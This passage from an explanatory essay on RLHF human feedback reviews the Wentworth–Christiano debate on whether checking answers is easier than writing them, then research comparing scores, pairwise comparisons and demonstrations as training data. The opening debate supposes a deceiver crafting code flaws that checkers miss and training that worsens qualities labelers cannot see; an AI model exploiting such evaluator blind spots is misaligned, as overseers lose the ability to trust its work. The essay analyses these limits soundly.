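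In the 2022 post, Wentworth gives a case in which checking is harder than writing. Almost any programmer can write a program that finishes running, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine, for every program, whether it will finish. Writing is easier in this case because the writer can choose a simple program, while the checker has to handle any program.

Christiano replied that a checker seldom has to accept a borderline case. If he asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and someone brings one that might be just over, he can ask for a taller pile instead of finding a better ruler. Likewise, if he can't tell whether a program will finish, he can ask for one where it's obvious.

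A labeler can do a little of this by preferring the answer that is easier to check, or by marking both answers invalid when the guidelines allow it. But a labeler choosing between two difficult answers can't ask for a simpler one, and always preferring the answer that is easier to check would penalize some correct answers to hard questions.

Wentworth thought Christiano's solution would fail against someone trying to deceive the checker, who would look for a program that seemed obviously fine but wasn't. Christiano answered, much as Leike does, that a security hole in a program may be very hard to find but is usually easy to confirm once somebody else has found it. He said he would be more impressed by an example of a real flaw that people could not confirm even after someone explained it. Wentworth responded that such flaws would mostly go unnoticed, so the shortage of examples is weak evidence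 that they are rare. He suggested that juries often can't tell which lawyer is right even after hearing both sides. Another commenter pointed out that juries might be unreliable for other reasons.

Two years later, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth wrote that he believes most objects in his house, such as his chair, keyboard or fridge, would usually turn out, if he studied them closely, to have a flaw that made his life worse and would have been worth paying to fix. For example, his neck sometimes gets sore at his desk, and it takes him a while to realize that the position of his chair and screen is causing it, because he adjusts to an awkward angle without noticing. Buyers overlook such flaws, so manufacturers have little reason to correct them.

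Several commenters objected that this answers a different claim. Judging something can be hard and still be easier than making it. It is easier to sit in a chair and find out whether it is comfortable than to build one, even if the sitter misses a flaw that will hurt their neck in a year. One commenter wrote that hidden flaws in a fridge would matter to the argument only if making a better fridge from scratch were easier than noticing them. Commenters also said that Wentworth had misdescribed Christiano, who doesn't believe that checking is generally easy.

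Wentworth replied that he wasn't claiming every important property is hard to check. He thinks one hard-to-check property is enough to block the plan of handing safety research to AI systems, if people's survival depends on that property. This is a reasonable answer for research with such high stakes, but it doesn't make the title of his first post a good objection to collecting comparisons. A developer choosing between paying for demonstrations and paying for comparisons needs to know which job people do better for the money. The fact that labelers miss flaws in code doesn't settle that, because the same labelers would also put flaws in code they wrote themselves.

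His chair example is more troubling for what happens after the choice. If labelers can see only some of the qualities that matter, training on their comparisons will improve those qualities in an assistant and leave the others to chance, or make them worse. Christiano accepts much of this. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he gives "Evaluating consequences is hard" as one reason the approach may run into difficulties or even become unworkable, and says he has long been interested in other techniques for overcoming its basic problems.

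## Is comparing two answers more reliable than scoring each alone?

A developer that pays people to judge answers can ask for absolute ratings instead of comparisons. Ratings seem more useful, because a score shows how good an answer is and any two scores can be turned into a comparison. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons in 2017, saying that people gave them more consistently, but they didn't test this. Researchers in several fields have tested it, some before 2017 and others since.

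### Why scores drift

Suppose two labelers score the same four answers from 1 to 7. These scores are invented.

| Answer | Labeler 1 | Labeler 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 5 |
| B | 6 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 1 |

The two labelers never give the same answer the same score, but both rank the answers A, B, C, D, so they would agree on all six comparisons. Scores can mislead when only one labeler scores each answer, which is cheaper. If labeler 2 scores A and labeler 1 scores B, then A gets 5 and B gets 6, so B ranks higher even though both labelers prefer A.

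We can write a labeler's score as *a* + *b* × quality, plus random error, where *a* is how lenient the labeler is and *b* is how widely they spread their scores. We can't interpret a score of 5 without knowing both *a* and *b*. When one labeler compares two answers, *a* adds the same amount to both scores and cancels out, and any positive *b* leaves their order the same, so labelers don't need to use the same zero point or unit.

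A developer can partly correct the scores by subtracting each labeler's average score and dividing by the spread of that labeler's scores. This assumes that all the labelers saw answers of similar quality. Otherwise, someone who happened to get the best answers will look lenient. It also assumes that *a* and *b* stay fixed, but a labeler who has just read ten bad answers may give a mediocre one a 5, then give the same answer a 3 an hour later. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) lists biases that change over time among the problems that comparisons avoid. A labeler's mood can still affect a comparison, but it affects both answers at once.

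Written definitions of each score help up to a point. In *A Comparison of Methods for Evaluating Generative IR* (2024), a study of how to judge generated answers to search queries, Arabzadeh and Clarke note that someone looking at a single answer may not know which grade to give it. They doubt that anyone can define the difference between "highly relevant" and "perfect" in a way that works for every query.

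Scores also bunch together. Liang, Zou and Yu (2020), in *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings*, examined 3,608 conversations between Amazon customers and a chatbot. After each one, the customer rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to talk to the chatbot again, and 44% of the scores were 5. An expert who read 50 of these top-rated conversations gave 27 of them a 4 or lower. Amazon's researchers had found that users who gave several conversations the same score could still put them in a clear order.

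### When the theory favours comparisons

A comparison avoids these problems but yields at most one bit of information. Shah and colleagues worked out when this is a good trade.

In their model, each of *d* items has a true quality. A score is that quality plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ_c. In a comparison, the judge perceives the difference between two qualities plus an error with standard deviation σ_o, and reports only which item seems better, as in Thurstone's model. The model has no separate term for differences between judges' scales, so they count as part of the scoring error.

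The developer collects *n* judgements in total, spread evenly over the items or over the pairs. Shah and colleagues then calculated the expected squared error per item when the developer uses the best possible method of estimation and the true qualities are the hardest ones to estimate. For scores, it is

$$\sigma_c^2\,\frac{d}{n}$$

and for comparisons it lies between

$$0.0008\,\kappa\,\sigma_o^2\,\frac{d}{n} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\sigma_o^2\,\frac{d}{n}$$

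The factor κ is at most ¼, and it shrinks as the possible range of qualities grows relative to σ_o. As in Thurstone's law, when one item wins almost every comparison, the results provide little information about how far apart the two items are.

Every expression contains *d*/*n*, so a larger budget doesn't change which format is better, provided it is large enough for the formulas to apply. The choice depends on the errors and the range of qualities. Comparisons are sure to be better when σ_c² is greater than 5σ_o²/κ², and scores are sure to be better when σ_c² is less than 0.0008κσ_o².

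These conditions are far apart. Even when κ is ¼, the first requires the scoring error to be about nine times the comparison error, and the second requires it to be less than a seventieth of the comparison error. Most real tasks presumably fall between the two, where the theorem doesn't settle the question. Shah and colleagues therefore advise developers to measure the errors of both formats on a few items whose true values they know.

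In the simple case of many items of nearly equal quality and plenty of judgements, a standard large-sample calculation with the same model gives comparisons the smaller error whenever σ_o is less than about 1.13 times σ_c. If judges compared two items by silently scoring each and subtracting, the two scoring errors would combine and σ_o would be 1.41 times σ_c, so scoring would be more accurate. Comparisons are more accurate only if people perceive a difference more precisely than that. If reading takes most of the effort, σ_o has to be less than about 0.8 times σ_c, because each comparison means reading two items.

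### Seven tasks on Mechanical Turk

Shah and colleagues tested whether people perceive differences more precisely. For each of seven tasks, they recruited 100 workers on Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned each worker to either score items or compare them. Workers estimated, for example, how much of a box a circle filled, or how many words in a paragraph were misspelled. The researchers turned the scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive items had the higher score. If people compared by scoring each item and subtracting, both versions should have contained about the same number of errors.

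The figures below come from the longer account of the same experiments, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015). For the first five tasks, an error is a wrong answer. The last two had no right answer, so the researchers counted how often workers disagreed with each other. The times are medians for the whole task.

| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Time, comparing | Time, scoring |
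|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Age from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distance between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

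Comparing produced fewer errors than scoring in six of the seven tasks. The difference was clear for circles and piano notes, which call for quick perceptual judgements. But scoring was slightly more consistent for rating taglines on originality, clarity and relevance, the task closest to judging a model's answers. Some figures also changed between versions of the work. For example, the 2014 paper gives an error of 46% for scoring distances, while the later one gives 20%.

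The time savings are less impressive than they look. Both versions contained the same items, but the comparison version showed them in pairs. If each item appeared in only one pair, workers who compared items made half as many judgments as those who scored them, in a little over half the time, so each comparison took about as long as a score.

For three tasks, the researchers also combined the answers of five workers to estimate the true values. Comparisons gave a much smaller squared error than scores for distances (0.168 against 0.330) and a somewhat smaller one for piano notes (0.444 against 0.508). For spelling mistakes, where the two formats had similar error rates, the squared errors were about the same (0.358 against 0.350). Comparisons recovered the order of the items better in all three tasks.

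### School essays

Schools have the longest experience with comparing pieces of writing. In *comparative judgement*, teachers or other judges read two essays at a time and choose the better one, and a formula like Bradley and Terry's turns their choices into a score for each essay. Researchers usually report a reliability between 0 and 1, which estimates the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between the essays rather than error.

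Steedle and Ferrara (2016), in *Evaluating Comparative Judgment as an Approach to Essay Scoring*, had judges compare pairs of essays that scorers had also marked with a rubric, a written description of what earns each mark. Reliability passed 0.80 once each essay had appeared in about nine comparisons. The resulting scores agreed with the rubric scores about as well as two professional scorers would be expected to agree with each other. A comparison took 94 seconds on average, compared with 119 for a rubric score.

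Comparing was therefore faster per judgement but slower per essay. Each essay appeared in nine comparisons, but each comparison covered two essays, so the total was 4.5 comparisons per essay. That comes to about seven minutes of work per essay, whereas two independent rubric scores would take about four. Part of the reliability comes from having several people read each essay, and a school could get some of the same benefit by averaging several scores.

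*A Meta-Analysis on the Reliability of Comparative Judgement* (Verhavert and colleagues, 2019) covers 49 assessments and reports that they needed 10 to 14 comparisons per piece of work to reach a reliability of 0.70, and 26 to 37 to reach 0.90. Developers usually collect far fewer comparisons of each answer and use the reward model to pool them.

Alastair Pollitt argued in *The Method of Adaptive Comparative Judgement* (2012) that a program could make better use of judges' time by choosing each new pair from essays with similar scores so far, since comparing an excellent essay with a terrible one reveals little. Pollitt reported very high reliabilities, often well above those of ordinary marking.

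Tom Bramley, a researcher at the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment, disputed these figures. In *Investigating the Reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (2015), he simulated adaptive designs and found that the usual formula could give a high reliability even when the simulated judges chose at random. If judges toss a coin, the program still pairs winners with winners and losers with losers after the first round. After four rounds, a few essays have won every time, including against other essays that had been winning. The formula counts those wins as evidence of great quality and spreads the essays' scores far apart. The lucky essays seldom meet the unlucky ones, so later comparisons don't correct the error.

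This criticism applies to the adaptive choice of pairs, not to comparison itself, and the problem largely disappears when pairs are chosen at random. A safer check in either case is to divide the judges into two groups, build a scale from each group's choices, and see how well the two scales match.

### Machine translation

Researchers who evaluate machine translation have switched back and forth between scoring and ranking. The organisers of the 2007 workshop on statistical machine translation had people score translations on five-point scales for fluency and adequacy (how much of the meaning survives), and also had people rank translations of the same sentence. *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch et al., 2007) reported that people agreed with each other more when ranking. Kappa (agreement beyond chance) was 0.37 for ranking, 0.25 for fluency and 0.23 for adequacy.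 Ranking was then the workshop's main method for about a decade.

A kappa of 0.37 is still low, and a ranking doesn't show whether the best translation is any good. Yvette Graham and colleagues developed *direct assessment*, in which people score one translation at a time from 0 to 100. They standardised each person's scores, as described above, to deal with drift, and included deliberately damaged translations to identify people who weren't paying attention. The organisers ran both methods in 2016, got similar rankings of the translation systems, and adopted direct assessment as the official method in 2017.

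By 2021 translation systems had improved enough to expose a weakness in crowd workers' scores. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag and colleagues (2021) had professional translators mark and classify every error in a text, and found that this ranked the systems quite differently than the crowd workers' scores did. More skilled judges and a more specific task seem to have mattered more here than whether the judges scored or ranked.

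Researchers have since returned to side-by-side judgement, now combined with error marking. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song and colleagues, 2025) compares three methods: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two translations side by side, and choosing the better of two translations. People agreed with each other more when they saw two translations, and they were more consistent in marking an error that appeared in both. But all three methods gave stable rankings of the translation systems. With enough judgements, a researcher who only wants to know which system is best can use any of them, and choosing the better translation takes the least work.

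### The same answers, scored and compared

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) reported in *Peering Through Preferences* that scoring language models' answers separately often gives a different result from comparing them directly. The two methods would mostly give the same result if they measured the same thing with different amounts of error.

The researchers took 500 pairs of answers written by Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023. Thirteen people on Mechanical Turk scored the answers one at a time from 1 to 7, and 13 others compared the pairs, with ties allowed. They combined three people's judgements for each pair in each format. The scores and the comparisons gave different results for 59.4% of the pairs.

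This sounds worse than it is, because it includes every case in which one format produced a tie and the other didn't.

| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same result in both formats | 40.6% |
| A tie in one format and a preference in the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite preferences | 14.2% |

People also disagree when they use the same format. Bansal and colleagues measured how often a fourth person's comparison matched the other three people's, giving half credit if only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Applying the same rule to the table gives 63.1% agreement between scores and comparisons, so the two formats disagreed about as much as one person disagrees with three others doing the same task. Since each format's result already combined three people, we might have expected somewhat better agreement, and some of the shortfall could come from the formats. But the scores and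 comparisons also came from different people, so the study can't cleanly separate the effect of the format from differences between people.

The participants' explanations suggest that the two formats draw attention to different things. In one case, people who compared two answers chose the denser one because they found the other dull, while people who scored the denser answer on its own marked it down heavily for not following the instructions.

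Bansal and colleagues also had judges score two answers shown together. These scores disagreed with the scores given to the same answers separately for 58% of pairs, again including ties. Judges used a scale from 1 to 7 in both cases, so seeing the other answer may have changed how they judged each one.

Liang and colleagues found a similar conflict in their chatbot data. Two researchers compared about 400 pairs of conversations, and their choices contradicted the users' scores in roughly a third of the pairs. How often this happened depended on how far apart the scores were.

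| Gap between the users' scores | Researchers preferred the lower-scored conversation |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 45% |
| 2 points | 38% |
| 3 points | 22% |
| 4 points | 16% |

When one user gives a 5 and another gives a 4, the difference is almost no evidence of which conversation was better. A gap of four points is much more informative, but the higher-rated conversation is still the worse one in about one case in six, assuming the researchers judged correctly. They may sometimes have been wrong, since they had only read the conversations and the users had taken part in them.

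The choice of format can also affect which model seems better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores from GPT-3.5 and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers from Alpaca-7B. People judged the chosen answers against those of an OpenAI model. When people compared answers, the reward model trained on comparisons raised Alpaca's win rate from 33.9% to 45.1%, and the one trained on scores raised it to 39.2%. When people scored answers, the two gains were almost equal, at about 4 and 5 percentage points. A developer that both trains and tests with comparisons may therefore overestimate their advantage.

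More careful data collection seems to shrink the difference. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), Nvidia's researchers had people compare pairs of answers that people had already rated for helpfulness, then trained reward models on each kind of label. The best model of each kind scored about 93% on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model can pick the better of two answers. A model trained first on ratings and then on comparisons reached 94.1%. Nvidia had removed outlying judgements, as it later did for HelpSteer3-Preference, so its ratings probably had less of the drift that makes comparisons attractive.

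### When the judge is a model

Using a language model as the judge removes some of the reasons why people's scores drift, because the model doesn't get tired and the same one can score every answer. But its scores can still fail to tell two answers apart. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, GPT-3.5 gave most of Alpaca's answers a 5 or a 6, so its scores tied for 57% of the pairs.

In *QuRating*, Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 to judge web documents for pretraining. As a test, they ranked ten documents by writing style themselves, then had the model either score each one from 1 to 10 or compare all 45 pairs. Agreement with their ranking, measured by Kendall's tau (1 for the same order, 0 for no relation), was 0.79 for comparisons and 0.61 for scores. Ignoring ties, the comparisons matched their order on about 40 of the 45 pairs, and the scores on about 36. Comparing took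 at least 45 judgements, while scoring took ten. Ten documents are too few to show how large the advantage of comparing usually is.

In *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test, with answers in 47 language varieties. They had models grade answers from 1 to 5 with a detailed rubric, then checked how often those grades implied the same preference or tie as people's grades. The models saw each answer on its own, on its own but with three graded examples, or next to the other answer to the same prompt.

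| Judge | Alone | Alone, with examples | Side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 40.5% | 39.4% | 57.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 37.4% | 38.6% | 55.3% |
| o3 | 45.1% | 44.7% | 58.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 41.7% | 44.0% | 59.2% |

The judges graded each answer in every condition and never had to choose between them, so the improvement came from seeing the answers together. Whitehouse and colleagues think the second answer serves as an anchor. The rubric results fit this explanation, because rubrics helped judges much more when they saw only one answer. However, the people whose grades were used as the standard had also seen the answers side by side, which may have favoured judges that did the same.

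Comparing answers can also work better than scoring them when the judgments are used for training. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, to write short fiction. For each prompt, the model wrote eight stories, and a frozen copy of the original model judged them on a list of criteria that grew during training. A story's reward was the share of the other seven that it beat. On FictionBench, a test that compares stories in pairs, the trained model beat the original 73.9% of the time. When the researchers replaced the comparisons with scores and kept everything else the same, the win rate fell to 55.7%.

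The drop was smaller on other tests. On a test that uses rubric scores, the model trained with comparisons got 80.9 and the model trained with scores got 79.6. This resembles the result with Alpaca, where the benefit of comparisons showed up mainly when the evaluation also used comparisons. The researchers also applied both methods to HealthBench, a set of health conversations, where comparisons improved on the original model by 14.6% and scores by 13.4%. They attribute the small gap to the criteria. A judge can check whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects without seeing another answer, but the quality of a plot is harder to judge that way.

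Irrelevant features can also sway a judge more easily when it compares answers than when it scores each alone. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi and colleagues (2025) gave weaker answers features that model judges tend to like but that don't make an answer better, such as an assertive tone. This flipped the judge's preference in about 35% of cases when it compared two answers, but in only 9% when it scored them separately. A judge that has to choose between similar answers looks for any difference, and tone may be the most visible one. With separate scores, it may well give both answers a 5 despite the difference in tone, because scores are coarse, though this also makes them miss real differences in quality.

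### What a comparison leaves out

When comparing two answers, a labeler who would score them 7 and 6 makes the same choice as one who would score them 2 and 1. Arabzadeh and Clarke point out that a developer who compares a system's answers only with one another cannot tell when the system is failing completely. They avoid this problem by comparing each answer with an example already known to be good, which someone first has to write or find.

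A comparison also doesn't show how much better one answer is than the other. Nearly every labeler may reject a story over one spelling mistake, even though the difference is small. Asking labelers how strongly they prefer an answer recovers some of this information, but they may not all mean the same thing by "much better", so the problem of differing units returns.

Some developers collect both comparisons and individual scores, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT and Nvidia did for HelpSteer3-Preference. Collecting the scores takes extra time, and they drift like any other scores. But a developer deciding whether an assistant is fit to answer medical questions needs them or something similar, because a new version could win 90% of its comparisons with the old one and still recommend dangerous doses.

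## What does training on comparisons add to training on written answers?

A comparison takes less time to produce than a written answer but gives a model far less to learn from, so researchers have tested which is the better use of a developer's money.

### How much information is in a label?

A comparison provides at most one bit of information on average, and less when the result is easy to predict. If a reward model already gives story A a 73% chance of beating story B, a labeler's choice between them provides 0.84 bits on average. Some of that information is noise. Under the simplest assumptions, each of InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with the majority 84% of the time, so each choice provided only about 0.36 bits about which answer the majority preferred.

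A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons but provides at most 18.5 bits of information, because nine answers have only 362,880 possible orders.

The information in a demonstration depends on the probability the model gave it before training. In bits, it is

$$-\sum_t \log_2 p_\theta(z_t \mid z_1,\dots,z_{t-1})$$

where the sum covers the tokens of the answer. This is the SFT loss, added up instead of averaged, with logarithms to base 2. In the invented example about the capital of France, the model gave "It is Paris." a probability of about 0.2%, so that demonstration provided about 9 bits. If the model gives every token of a 500-token answer a probability of one quarter, the answer provides 1,000 bits, as many as 1,000 perfectly reliable comparisons.

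Much of this information is only about wording. Of the 9 bits in "It is Paris.", more than 4 came from the opening word "It" and more than 3 from the closing marker. "Paris" provided only 0.15 bits, because the model was already 90% sure of it. The closing marker was useful, but an equally good demonstration could have begun with "Paris", so the bits from "It" taught the model nothing a user would care about. SFT doesn't distinguish the choices that make an answer good from those that only make it different from other good answers.

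A labeler's comparison provides one bit of information about which answer is better, and if the model being trained wrote both answers, that bit is also feedback on the model's own behavior. Suppose an assistant ends half its replies by repeating what it has just said. Training on a demonstration without the repetition makes the habit slightly less likely, along with everything else the demonstration doesn't contain. If a labeler prefers a reply without the repetition to one with it, training on that comparison directly discourages the habit.

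The one-bit limit applies only to what the labeler adds. The training data also contains the two answers, and if a stronger model wrote the preferred one, DPO can teach a weaker model to write more like the stronger model, much as a demonstration would. Experiments that use other models' answers therefore mix learning from the labeler's choices with learning from the answers themselves.

### Early results

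*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell et al., 2021), an early Anthropic study, compared models trained to imitate good examples with models trained to rank better examples above worse ones. It tested how well each model could tell better examples from worse ones. The models trained on rankings did much better, and often improved more as they got larger. When the examples were simply right or wrong, with no finer order to learn, training a model to tell them apart worked about as well as imitation. These tests measured how well models judge text, which training on rankings teaches directly, so they are only indirect evidence about how well models write.

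OpenAI's work on Reddit summaries did test writing. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with comparisons to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. But the supervised model had learned from those same references, which Reddit users had written to summarize their own posts. Wu and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier project, later wrote that these are often not good summaries, so a model that imitates them well will also write poor ones. The experiment showed that training with comparisons beat training on poor demonstrations, but it did not test whether comparisons would beat the same number of good demonstrations.

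For InstructGPT, labelers wrote the demonstrations more carefully. Ouyang and colleagues report that labelers rated GPT-3 lowest, GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt higher, the SFT model higher still, and the models trained with RLHF highest. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the same-sized SFT model 73.4 ± 2% of the time.

This is a large gain, but InstructGPT also had more human data, because it learned from labelers' rankings as well as their demonstrations. The result shows that comparisons are worth adding to demonstrations, but not how much OpenAI would have gained by spending the same money on more demonstrations.

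### The same labelers, writing and comparing

In their work on summarising novels, Wu and colleagues directly tested what comparisons add to demonstrations, though only for summaries of single passages. The same labelers wrote the demonstrations and made the comparisons. The researchers finetuned a 6-billion-parameter model on 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 demonstrations. For the versions trained on 5,000 and 10,000, labelers then compared about the same number of pairs of each model's own summaries. The researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model and ran one round of reinforcement learning.

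| Training data | Result |
|---|---|
| 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons | About as good as 10,000 demonstrations |
| 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons | Clearly better than 20,000 demonstrations |

At the smaller size, a comparison helped about as much as a demonstration, though it contained a tiny fraction of the information. Each comparison also took about a third as long, so in both rows the mixed set needed two thirds as much labeler time as the set with only demonstrations.

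The advantage grew because the model learned what a summary of a passage should look like from the first few thousand demonstrations, and another 10,000 could add little. Wu and colleagues conclude that comparisons are more efficient once the model's summaries have passed a certain quality. This fits the argument about searching for an answer, since choosing between two samples is most useful when at least one is good.

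It is the fairest early test, but it covers one task, one model size and two data mixtures. Wu and colleagues also found that more training with comparisons didn't always help. When they expanded training from the early part of each book to the whole book, their last 175-billion-parameter model was noticeably worse than the one before.

### Dividing a budget

In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) studied how a developer should divide a fixed amount of data between demonstrations and comparisons. They ran over 1,000 finetuning experiments, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with budgets of 100 to 20,000 examples. Demonstrations made up 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of the data. They trained the models on the demonstrations first, then on the comparisons with DPO. The tasks were summarization, general helpfulness, following precise instructions, and grade-school maths.

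With fewer than about 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone worked best. With larger budgets, the best mixture usually contained more comparisons. On every task except following instructions, 5,000 examples with 25% demonstrations did about as well as 20,000 with 75%. Adding comparisons helped less in maths, where even the best mixture was only modestly better than demonstrations alone.

The summarization result has the same weakness as OpenAI's, because the demonstrations again came from Reddit users. The comparisons also differed from those in the test by Wu and colleagues. Raghavendra and colleagues used fixed sets of pairs, mostly published by other projects, so the model seldom got feedback on its own answers. That probably made the comparisons less useful for correcting the model's particular faults. But the preferred answers could serve partly as extra demonstrations. These effects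 work in opposite directions, and the experiments don't separate them.

### Why skipping demonstrations failed in maths

Training on comparisons alone worked badly, which Raghavendra and colleagues call the *cold-start problem*. Small models improved little or not at all on any of the tasks. Larger ones eventually improved at summarising and following instructions, but much less at maths.

To find the cause, the researchers read 50 of the model's answers to maths problems. The base model often gave only a word or a phrase, even when the system message told it to work step by step in a set format. After DPO on 10,000 comparisons, it showed its working more often, but it still didn't follow the format and got only a few more problems right. When they used less than 10% of the same budget for demonstrations, the model learned the format, and its results on tests such as GSM8K improved by 15–20%.

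The researchers attribute the failure to DPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model. If that model almost never works through a problem in steps, learning to do so means moving a long way from it. A weaker penalty helped slightly, which fits this explanation. Starting from a model that already works through problems in steps removes most of the difficulty. They saw the same pattern with KTO, an alternative to DPO.

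The cold-start problem is less severe in some kinds of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from a base model without demonstrations, using problems whose answers a program could check. But its base model was far larger than the ones in this study, and the model sampled new answers throughout training, so a rare worked solution could earn a reward and become more common.

### What the labels cost

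*Balancing the Budget* counts a demonstration and a comparison as one example each in its main results, as if they cost the same. Raghavendra and colleagues then checked whether their conclusions depended on this assumption. They had used GPT-4o to produce their maths data, at $0.0023 per demonstration and $0.0011 per comparison, so a demonstration cost about twice as much.

For human labels, they rely on two earlier estimates, $0.50 to $1.00 for a demonstration and $0.67 for a comparison. They describe a demonstration as costing one to two times as much as a comparison, but these prices give a range of about 0.75 to 1.5 times, so a demonstration might even be cheaper. Neither estimate comes from a commercial contract for training an assistant, and Lambert's 2026 estimate for a human comparison is higher.

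The researchers therefore tried several other cost ratios, with a demonstration costing anywhere from ten times as much as a comparison to a fifth as much. In most cases it was still best to buy some demonstrations first and then spend mainly on comparisons. Spending mainly on demonstrations made sense only for small budgets, or when a demonstration was much cheaper than a comparison.

The calculation assumes that the developer already has the prompts and that researchers' time costs the same for both methods. Both assumptions are more reasonable for DPO on a fixed dataset than for full RLHF, which requires a reward model, repeated sampling and more tuning. A small team could sensibly choose demonstrations to avoid that work, even if comparisons would improve the model more per dollar spent on labels.

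### When none of the samples is good

A labeler can only choose between the answers on the screen. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Sagtani and Garg, 2026) gives an example of what can happen when a model never writes a better answer. In that study, a program graded each answer instead of people comparing them, and reinforcement learning favoured the answers that scored higher than others to the same prompt.

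Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had to use logs and settings from the training of AI models to name the fault in the training, calculate certain quantities and correct the settings. This table gives its average score, out of 1, on a set of hard problems.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 0.309 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.325 |
| SFT on 1,200 correct answers | 0.828 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 0.830 |

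After supervised finetuning, reinforcement learning added 0.22 percentage points on the problems chosen for the main test, too little to distinguish from zero. On problems with unfamiliar wording and variations, it added 0.33 points, just enough to detect.

Sagtani and Garg suggest that the model's remaining mistakes were too consistent. On 95 of the 160 hard problems that the SFT model hadn't fully solved, its three test answers all got the same score. If every sample contains the same mistake, none is better than the others, so the algorithm has nothing to learn from. A labeler comparing two such answers would also have no basis for preferring one. A demonstration can still show the model the right answer, because it doesn't depend on what the model writes.

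The test favoured demonstrations in other ways too. The program that created each problem supplied a perfect answer to it. Each problem had one correct result in a fixed format, so the demonstrations carried very little information about optional wording. The researchers ran only 60 steps of reinforcement learning on one small model, and they limit their claim to that scale. The result is a useful exception because it shows that reinforcement learning may add little when good demonstrations are easy to produce and answers are either right or wrong.

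### Teaching one person's style

It is similarly difficult to teach an assistant a person's writing style through comparisons. Suppose someone writes blunt, two-line emails, and the assistant always writes three polite paragraphs. One of the person's own emails would show the assistant what they want, while a comparison of two of its drafts would only show which polite version they find less annoying.

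*Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) describes DITTO, a method that needs fewer than ten demonstrations from one person. It starts with a short round of SFT on these demonstrations. The model then writes several answers to each of the same prompts, and DITTO treats the person's answer as better than all of them. DPO then trains the model on these comparisons, and the process repeats with the newly trained model.

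The researchers also keep the model's earlier answers. In each batch, 70% of the pairs compare a demonstration with an answer from the current model, and 20% compare one with an answer from an earlier version. The other 10% compare answers from two versions of the model, and the later version's answer counts as better. That assumption can be wrong for any given pair, but the researchers found that the model tended to improve from one round to the next.

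On emails, blog posts and articles by particular authors, DITTO with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model had an average win rate 11 percentage points higher than SFT and 18 points higher than GPT-4 prompted with examples of the author's writing. In a study with 16 people, who edited GPT-4's emails until they were satisfied, DITTO's win rate was 12 points higher than SFT's and 27.9 points higher than that of prompts the participants had written themselves.

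Shaikh and colleagues also compared DITTO with training on people's choices between pairs of answers, and reported that demonstrations were about ten times as sample-efficient. This seems to conflict with the result from book summaries, but the tasks differ. The summarization model had already learned what labelers wanted from thousands of demonstrations, whereas a general assistant has learned nothing about one particular person, and comparisons between its drafts are a slow way to teach it what that person wants.

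DITTO also separates the kind of data people provide from the kind of data the model trains on, which other experiments combine. It uses only demonstrations from people but trains on comparisons, and it did better than SFT on the same demonstrations. A developer can therefore prefer to collect demonstrations from people and still prefer to train on comparisons.

Contrasting a person's answer with the model's doesn't explain the gain by itself. An earlier method, SPIN, also does this, but DITTO's win rate was 20.2 points higher, which puts SPIN well below plain SFT on these tests. Swamy and colleagues prove that a simplified version of SPIN changes the model, on average, in exactly the same way as SFT. Shaikh and colleagues found that the pairs involving earlier versions of the model were important, because they helped prevent overfitting to so few examples.

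The method assumes that the person's answer is better than anything the model writes. That is almost true by definition when the aim is to write like that person. It would be a poor assumption for a medical question, where a strong model may well give a better answer than a hurried labeler.

### The same comparisons, used in two ways

DITTO's result raises the question of why the training method matters when the human data is the same. Swamy and colleagues studied this question for training on comparisons. They call DPO on a fixed set of comparisons an *offline* method, and RLHF, which also uses new answers from the assistant, an *online* one.

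The reward model learns people's preferences only from the same comparisons, and the online method adds its estimates for new answers but no new human judgements. A general result in information theory, the *data processing inequality*, says that processing data can't increase the information it holds about its source. Training a reward model can therefore only preserve or lose information about what people prefer, so it seems at first that the online method can't be better.

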